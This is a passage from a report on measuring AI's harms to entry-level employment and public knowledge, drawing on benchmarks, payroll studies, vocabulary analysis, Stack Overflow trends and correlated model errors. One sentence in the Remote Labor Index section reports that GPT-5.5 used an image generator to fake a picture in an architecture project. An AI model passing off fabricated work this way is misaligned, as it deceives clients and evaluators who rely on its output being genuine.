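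More detailed reports would do little to help count harms that build up gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that its data probably undercount dependency and subtle persuasion because these rarely produce a distinct event to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and providers' data for harms that are too diffuse or private for incident reports.

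They also propose that researchers begin by asking precisely how many harmful events occur in a given period among a group exposed to a possible cause of harm. For hiring, the question might be how many junior posts are lost each year because of AI at accounting firms that use it. A survey could find the firms and count their junior staff, but attributing losses to AI is harder because it requires estimating how many posts there would have been without it.

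## Entry-level jobs and the spread of AI

Tests of models can show what work AI is able to do, and therefore where junior jobs might be lost. Payroll records can then show whether jobs there have become scarcer. The tests can't show how many junior jobs there would have been without AI.

### Scoring occupations

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, provides some of the most widely used scores, based on ratings of the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. In the version that economists often use, a task gets one point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, half a point if that would require extra software built on the model, and otherwise none. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its tasks'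 points. If a bookkeeper had ten equally important tasks, and four scored 1, four scored 0.5 and two scored 0, the occupation would score 0.6.

OpenAI's GPT-4 produced one set of these ratings by reading descriptions of the tasks, without performing them. The score describes an occupation rather than an individual model, and it reflects a judgment about what language models in general could do.

The Anthropic Economic Index instead measures what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic matches queries to O*NET tasks and estimates how often users hand over a task completely (automation) and how often they work through it with Claude (augmentation). This is evidence of real use, but the matching may count a student's request to fix a homework program as a software developer's task.

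### Testing models on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models directly on work tasks. As Brand and Burnham explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

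A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models with one another on GDPval tasks and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are within ten points, well inside the margin of error. Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1,600, according to the standard Elo formula. The ratings don't measure how models compare with human professionals.

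The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took people an average of 28.9 hours each and cost clients an average of $633. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

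When the index was released, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures depend on human judges. When the researchers tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by inspecting the 3D model.

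In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference arises because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index favors long multimedia projects such as animation and architectural drawings. An official estimating how much office work AI could do would have reached very different conclusions depending on which test they used.

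Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested those two newer models and four others, and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

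### Why a high score need not mean fewer jobs

Passing these tests is not the same as doing a job. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index the model gets everything it needs at the start, while employees have to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback and keep track of several projects. The Remote Labor Index excludes all work that requires direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham expect that even if a model scored almost perfectly, workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

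Cost also matters. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If a client spent the full amount every time and could use 15.8% of the results, each usable project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost could be much lower, because many projects would not use the full budget and clients would learn which ones to give to AI. But clients would also have to pay someone to check the results.

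Even where AI saves money, its effect on jobs depends on how many firms adopt it and how much more of the product customers buy, neither of which affects the model's test score. Suppose customers buy bookkeeping that takes 1,000 hours a week, and AI saves a quarter of the hours at firms that use it, after allowing for time spent checking its work. If firms doing half of the work adopt it, the hours needed fall to 875. If bookkeeping then becomes cheaper and customers buy 10% more of it, the total rises to about 963 hours. If they buy 20% more, it rises to 1,050, which is more than before AI.

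Firms can also reorganize work in ways that affect some employees more than others. A 23-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old programmer have the same exposure score because they have the same occupation. If the older one can use AI to do a trainee's work, the firm may keep the senior job and stop advertising trainee jobs. An exposure score would not predict that difference, so researchers need data on who is employed.

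### What the payroll records show

The August 2026 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has such data through June 2026. ADP handles payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The main sample covers firms with records in every month since January 2021. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees per month. The researchers used the GPT-4 ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

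They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The young were the exception. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Comparing the two gives the headline figure:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

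For every 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 890. There would be 1,100 if their number had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100.

The 19% figure isn't directly comparable with the 16% in the November 2025 version, because the 16% came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the simpler measure used now, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in just under a year.

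The 19% also doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. The calculation uses less exposed jobs to estimate what would have happened without AI, but AI could have affected those jobs too, by leading graduates who would have become programmers to take other work.

The study's figures show how much this could matter. About 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so out of 1,000 young workers, 570 were in exposed jobs and 430 were in the rest. After the changes, the numbers are about 507 and 473, or 980 in total. Suppose that without AI both groups would have shrunk by 2%, leaving the same total. Exposed jobs would then have employed 559 young people. AI would have reduced that number by about 9%, rather than 19%, and would have shifted young workers toward less exposed jobs without reducing how many had jobs.

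Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether more workers were switching between exposure groups and found no meaningful change. That makes this explanation less likely for people who already had jobs, but the check misses people whose first job is in a less exposed occupation, because they never switched.

### Fewer openings rather than more layoffs

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if firms had been replacing their young staff with AI. Trends in base pay also differed little between exposed and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

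Incident databases rarely capture vacancies that never appear, but payroll records can show the drop in hiring.

The pattern differs by type of work. Employment has weakened for young software developers and customer service representatives, while Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows employment growing faster for young home health aides than for older ones. The researchers suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, gained through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but in the payroll data codified knowledge largely overlaps with education, and its link to slower employment growth among young people is no longer significant once the researchers adjust for education.

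### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they can't yet answer this question definitively.

Some of the evidence does point to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's Claude use that was automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point above age 50. Occupations with more augmentation showed no such decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most relative to their labor force. Rising interest rates or more remote work wouldn't obviously produce this combination.

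The researchers also adjusted directly for other explanations. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records since 2018 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Relative change, in percentage points | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
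| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It's impossible to tell from the data which is right, because exposed jobs and graduate jobs are mostly the same jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, since a gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

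Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI was already diverging before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and came before ChatGPT's release. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have ended there, whereas the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against attributing the whole gap to the end of the pandemic boom, but it doesn't rule out some other lasting change that began around 2020 and affects the same occupations.

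A February 2026 analysis on the Canaries dashboard, using the broadest set of adjustments, shows that declines in AI-exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that earlier declines were probably not due to AI.

**National surveys.** The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew faster in the survey but slightly slower in the payroll data. Recent changes in how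 the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement. Some of the young people missing from ADP's firms may also have found work at firms outside the sample.

**Changes within firms.** A firm in trouble may stop hiring for every kind of job, so the researchers also compared occupations within the same firms. In August 2025, this comparison suggested a decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With the same rules for selecting firms, but better matching of occupations and newer data, the estimate is about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. Shrinking firms therefore don't fully explain the decline, but its size depends a good deal on choices that reasonable economists could make differently.

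Given these results, AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but it is unlikely to account for the full 19%.

### Research that finds little or no effect

Several well-known papers report small effects or none, but some of them conflict with the payroll results less than they seem to. In 2025, Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale and Eckhardt and Goldschlag at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found no widespread decline in employment in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same for workers of all ages taken together, and cite both papers in support.

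A real shortfall could be hidden by ordinary fluctuations in a national jobs figure because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs. The whole shortfall therefore comes to less than 1% of total employment.

Fairlie and Wu's September 2026 paper provides some of the newest evidence. They concentrated on June to August because recent graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. Including these graduates added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate still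 showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was related to whether an occupation's work could be done remotely.

This weakens the case that AI is keeping large numbers of graduates out of work. It is less informative about whether AI is closing off particular careers, since some graduates may have taken jobs less exposed to AI. Even in the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

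Studies disagree more directly over remote work. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied almost the same method to ADP's payroll records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and they identified junior workers by role rather than age. Profiles depend on what people choose to post, and ADP's records cover only the firms that use it. It isn't clear which distorts the results more.

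Other evidence supports the payroll findings. Tucker (2026), an economist at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, which are much less selective than a sample of one company's clients. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

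### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not an employer uses it. Comparing employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't seems a more natural way to find its effect, but these comparisons have also produced mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found only small effects in Denmark.

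Such comparisons have their own weaknesses, several of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention. Firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company may buy it while hiring more people, which would make AI look good for jobs, and a struggling one may buy it to cut costs. Adoption is also hard to measure, since employees at a firm with no AI subscription may use chatbots on their own accounts. And a firm that expects to adopt AI next year may already have stopped hiring trainees but would still count as a non-adopter, which would make AI's effect look smaller.

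Competition between firms can also distort comparisons between those that adopt AI and those that don't. Suppose adopters win clients from their rivals and increase their junior staff by 5%, while the rivals, which started with the same number of juniors, lose 5%. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that AI raises junior employment by 10 percentage points, although the total hasn't changed. The Danish and American results could differ for any of these reasons, or because they cover different countries, dates and outcomes.

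### Which model is responsible?

None of this research can attribute lost jobs to a particular model. Some of the payroll study's results sort occupations by how people use Claude, but the study uses Claude's logs only as a guide to where people use AI in general. Its employment figures reflect the effects of every model on the market, along with everything else that happened to those jobs. It would be another case of the ecological fallacy to conclude that Claude caused a fall in hiring because the fall occurred in occupations where people use Claude to automate work.

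The choice of model matters little to the result. The researchers repeated the analysis with a score based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and with several scores that don't use chatbot logs at all. On each measure, young people's employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed groups. This agreement makes the finding about exposed occupations more credible. It also means that the scores based on chatbot logs reflect features of the jobs, such as how much writing and coding they involve, which depend little on Claude.

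Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't find out which model each employer adopted, or when, because ADP's records identify firms only by anonymous codes. With that information, they could follow junior employment at each firm before and after adoption and compare firms that chose different models. The sudden withdrawal of one model can also serve as a natural experiment, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT did.

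In a hypothetical example, employer records show that junior employment fell over a year by 8% at firms that adopted model A, 6% at similar firms that adopted model B, and 3% at similar firms that adopted neither. The effect of using A, compared with using neither model, is then about 5 percentage points. But if A's developer had withdrawn it and all of its customers had switched to B, their junior employment would still have fallen by 6%, so A's marginal contribution is only about 2 points.

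A difference that small would be hard to detect. If changes in junior employment had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, researchers would need about 1,600 firms using each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. They would also have to account for firms that use several models at once and for software makers that replace the underlying model without telling customers.

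Most of the necessary records probably exist, but different organizations hold them. AI companies know which businesses pay for their models and when each began paying, and payroll companies know how many junior workers those businesses employ. A national statistics office could link these records without revealing any firm's identity to researchers, as these offices already do with tax and employment records. If a firm uses a model through another company's software, the office would also need that company's records.

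## Uniform writing and errors shared by many models

Unlike payroll records, published text can show signs that AI helped produce it. Researchers can use these signs to look for damage to public knowledge, meaning shared facts and ideas rather than the distorted beliefs of individual users. They can also ask many models the same questions and check whether they make the same mistakes.

### Counting excess words

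Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating deaths in a pandemic, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to the words in 15.1 million abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers, from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The method has five steps:

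1. For each word, calculate the share of each year's abstracts that contain it.
2. Project the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024, to estimate how common the word would have been without AI. The researchers left out 2023 because AI could already have affected it. If a word was becoming rarer, they assumed that its use would have held steady.
3. Subtract the expected share from the actual share. For "potential", the excess was 5.2 percentage points.
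4. Separate content words, such as "masks", from style words, such as "delves", which authors can use whatever their topic.
5. Combine many style words, and calculate the excess share of abstracts that contain at least one of them.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The words that surged during the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "lockdown", while those that surged in 2024 were almost all style words, 379 in total. No new disease or research topic would explain that change.

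A group of 291 rare style words had a combined excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", had an excess of 13.4. The researchers concluded that AI had helped write or edit at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. The same calculation for four words about COVID-19 in 2021 gave 6.9%.

The true share is higher for two reasons. Some abstracts edited with AI contain none of the chosen words, and others would have contained one anyway, so they add nothing to the excess. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to correct for both. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but only the other 67% of abstracts could have gained the word. The minimum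 share of abstracts written or edited with AI is therefore higher:

minimum share = (actual − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25%

The researchers then used a group of words so large that nearly every text edited with AI should contain at least one of them. This brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

It gave much higher figures for open-access biomedical papers: 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. The December figure for full papers was 89%, partly because one AI-edited passage is enough for a paper to count. The estimate for 2024 rose from 13.5% to 31% mostly because the method was better, although the two samples of papers also differ.

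These estimates depend on knowing how people would write without AI, which gets harder every year. Authors may pick up words that AI uses often, which would make the estimate too high, or deliberately avoid them, which would make it too low. Still, the estimates are plausible, given that more than 70% of respondents in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing.

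### From words to models, and from use to harm

Kobak and colleagues can't separate the influence of different models. That would be possible in principle if the models had different favorite words. Suppose human authors almost never use two particular words. The first appears in 30% of the abstracts that model A edits and 10% of those that model B edits, and the second appears in 10% of A's and 30% of B's. If 7% of all abstracts contain the first word and 5% contain the second, there are two equations:

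0.3a + 0.1b = 0.07

0.1a + 0.3b = 0.05

Solving the equations shows that A edited 20% of the abstracts (a) and B edited 10% (b). But if the two models used each word as often as each other, the equations would give only the sum of a and b.

The calculation also requires knowing how often each model uses each word when scientists work with it, which depends on their instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that measured AI vocabulary by prompting popular models. Both examined computer-science abstracts from early 2024, but one estimated that 35% involved AI and the other estimated 18%. The total is therefore uncertain, and dividing it among models would be even harder. A word that surged soon after one model's release would be a useful clue, but publication delays can make it unclear when the surge began.

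Even a reliable trace of one model would show only that people used it. A Korean biologist may write a paper in Korean, use AI to translate it, and then check every sentence. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the UK involved AI in 2025. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of a fixed set of marker words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. These figures show that writing has become more uniform, but the change may also mean that fewer good papers are overlooked because of awkward English.

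Evidence of harm would have to come from something else, such as a rise in invented citations or a narrower range of ideas. The obvious test would be to compare papers written with and without AI on these measures, but the word method can't separate the two groups, because it estimates what share of a large set of papers involved AI without identifying which ones.

### Fewer public questions

AI may also lead people to contribute less to public knowledge. The clearest decline is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), monthly new questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and fell to 1,442 in July 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions, so the real fall was probably slightly larger.

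AI can't explain the whole decline, which began before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points out. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. From 2022 to 2025, the total fell by 92%. Many users had long complained of hostile moderation, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, got no reply or met some other obstacle.

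To separate ChatGPT's effect from such trends, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. The early version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), explains that these were Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. It estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell 16% relative to those sites. The published version estimated a 25% fall within six months.

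The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest that AI caused the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow had covered heavily, where models had the most training material.

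A mature archive could have a similar effect, since someone has probably already answered most easy questions on popular topics. But that should happen gradually, and Han and colleagues found no comparable shift in topics between 2019 and 2022. Moderation is harder to rule out. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that the decline was concentrated among newer users, who are also the most likely to have had a bad experience. Moderation and ChatGPT may have worked together, with ChatGPT giving frustrated users somewhere else to go.

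Advanced questions became a larger share of a much smaller total. If the whole site followed the pattern for Python, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 15,000 a month in 2022 to under 2,000 in late 2025. People would then be posting far fewer hard questions as well as fewer easy ones.

ChatGPT had few serious rivals in the first six months, so that period comes unusually close to showing the effect of one product. Even so, ChatGPT's marginal contribution may have been smaller than 25%, since programmers might soon have moved to another chatbot if ChatGPT had never existed. The later decline reflects many chatbots and coding tools.

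A fall in posts is also an imperfect measure of harm. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in seconds is better off, but other people can't read that answer or correct it, and future models have less human writing to train on.

Other sites show smaller changes or none. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the communities it covers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant drop in edits or editors in twelve language editions of Wikipedia, although page views may have grown more slowly where ChatGPT was available.

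*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared new articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with new articles that don't. After ChatGPT's launch, edits rose for the dissimilar articles and barely changed for the similar ones. ChatGPT may have prevented a rise in edits to the similar articles, or something else may have drawn editors to the dissimilar ones. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell 8% over a year, but that figure concerns readers rather than contributors, and search engines that summarize articles could have caused the fall.

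### Three models that each fail 10% of the time

Counts of words and posts can't show whether models spread the same errors. To find that out, researchers have to examine several models together.

Suppose three models each give a wrong answer in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all three fail in 10% of cases.

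| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Cases where at least one model fails | 27.1% | 10% |
| Cases where all three fail | 0.1% | 10% |
| Model A's errors that B or C would get right | 99% | 0% |

Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against two others would nearly always find an error in the first situation, but in the second, the other two would seem to confirm the error.

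Separate tests can measure only the first row, which is the same in both situations. If the testers use different questions for each model, no analysis of their results can tell the situations apart. But if all three models answer the same questions and the testers record each answer, they can count how often all three fail. Even 100 shared questions would usually be enough to distinguish these extremes. With identical failures, all three models would fail on the same ten or so questions, while with independent failures there would be a 90% chance that all three never failed on the same question.

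### People failed by every system

This way of evaluating models comes from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They were concerned with people failed by every available system, such as a good job candidate whom every firm's software rejects. One acceptance can make a great difference to that person, but an average error rate doesn't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere.

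The researchers analyzed commercial systems that recognized spoken commands, emotions in faces, or positive and negative opinions in text. Three systems were tested on each of 11 datasets. The researchers then compared the number of cases that all three got wrong with the number expected if the systems failed independently.

On one set of spoken commands, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed in 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of cases. If these failures were independent, all three systems would have failed on the same command in about 2.7% of cases, but they did so in 12.9%. In all 11 datasets studied, failures coincided more often than they would have if they were independent.

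Improving one system did little for people whom every system failed. When Amazon's error rate on a set of Chinese reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, it fixed 78 reviews that both other systems also got wrong. But it began to fail on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong didn't change. Across all the improvements studied, only 10% of the gains were on cases that both other systems failed, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains. A better score for one model is therefore weak evidence that fewer people are failed by every model.

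Human experts share errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors coincided more than those of two AI models. But the models' shared errors were most common on images of the darkest skin, relative to the rate expected if the models erred independently. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing people with AI could therefore reduce shared errors overall while concentrating them on one group.

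### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

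On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. On the second, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

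Exceeding the rate expected by chance is a low standard, because some questions would mislead almost anyone. Models can also fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if the models share no flaw. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 cases are hard, and each of three models independently fails on half of those and on none of the others. Each model fails in 10% of all cases, but all three fail on one-eighth of the hard cases. That is 25 cases, or 2.5% of the total, which is 25 times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates.

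*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted for question difficulty on the same two leaderboards, and the correlations between models became much weaker, with some turning slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If every model fails on the same kind of question, those questions will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the shared errors that researchers are looking for. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, but correlated once other companies' models were included.

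Counting shared failures is therefore easier than deciding whether there are too many. Someone who gets a wrong answer from all three models is misinformed whether the question was hard or the models share a flaw. The cause matters for the remedy, though, because more varied models would help much less with a question that is hard for any model.

Shared errors can also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. A test that relies on an AI grader could therefore miss a harm that many models share, even when its questions are good.

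### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests for a poem or slogan have no wrong answer, but models might still narrow the range of ideas people encounter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two lists are identical apart from scale.

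Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average, though they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive style.

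*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures make models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, but noted that it was not a matched baseline. Answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they will be more similar than that even if their ideas differ. When answers to the same request expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72.

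An effect remained after this correction. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. In the metaphors about time, rivers also appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and 80% of those they collected from newer models.

Neither paper shows whether people would do better. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, so models may favor it because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison with people, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Models' answers are therefore probably less varied than people's on some tasks,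 though not necessarily on the requests in the *Artificial Hivemind* dataset.

The similarity also depends partly on how people use the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried simple changes to the request, such as telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were impossible to classify. A company could add such instructions to its product without retraining the model, so a test of the model alone could overstate how uniform its users' writing will become.

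### Where shared errors come from

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. If a false claim appears on thousands of websites, many models may learn it, even if no company copied another. But many people would already believe a claim that widespread, so the models might add little to the error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes uniformity to training models on the answers people prefer, which most large developers do. In its experiments, the forecasts of ten copies of the same model were only about as useful as those of 1.4 independent forecasters. Copies of one model naturally make similar errors, so this figure doesn't show how much the method makes different companies' models alike. Kim and colleagues' finding that models with the same architecture share more errors also fits this explanation, but such models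 often share training data as well.

**Imitation.** A developer may train its model on another model's answers, deliberately or because those answers have spread across the web. Unintended imitation is becoming more likely as people publish more text written with AI's help. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe phone cases. They suggest that shared data or AI-written training text may explain such overlaps, but say the exact causes are unclear because companies keep training details private.

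An error that only one model would make could help to identify imitation. Suppose model A invents a book title, and model B, trained six months later, recommends a book with that title. Shared human-written training data would be an unlikely explanation. If both models instead repeat an old misconception about vitamins, the error is weak evidence of whether B copied A.

The clearest evidence would come from training several models that differ in only one respect, such as their data or their post-training. Companies could run this experiment, but outsiders can run it only with smaller models. Without such evidence, choosing models from different companies does not reliably ensure variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of companies behind a set of models may overstate how independent those models are.

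### Is diversity worth a loss of accuracy?

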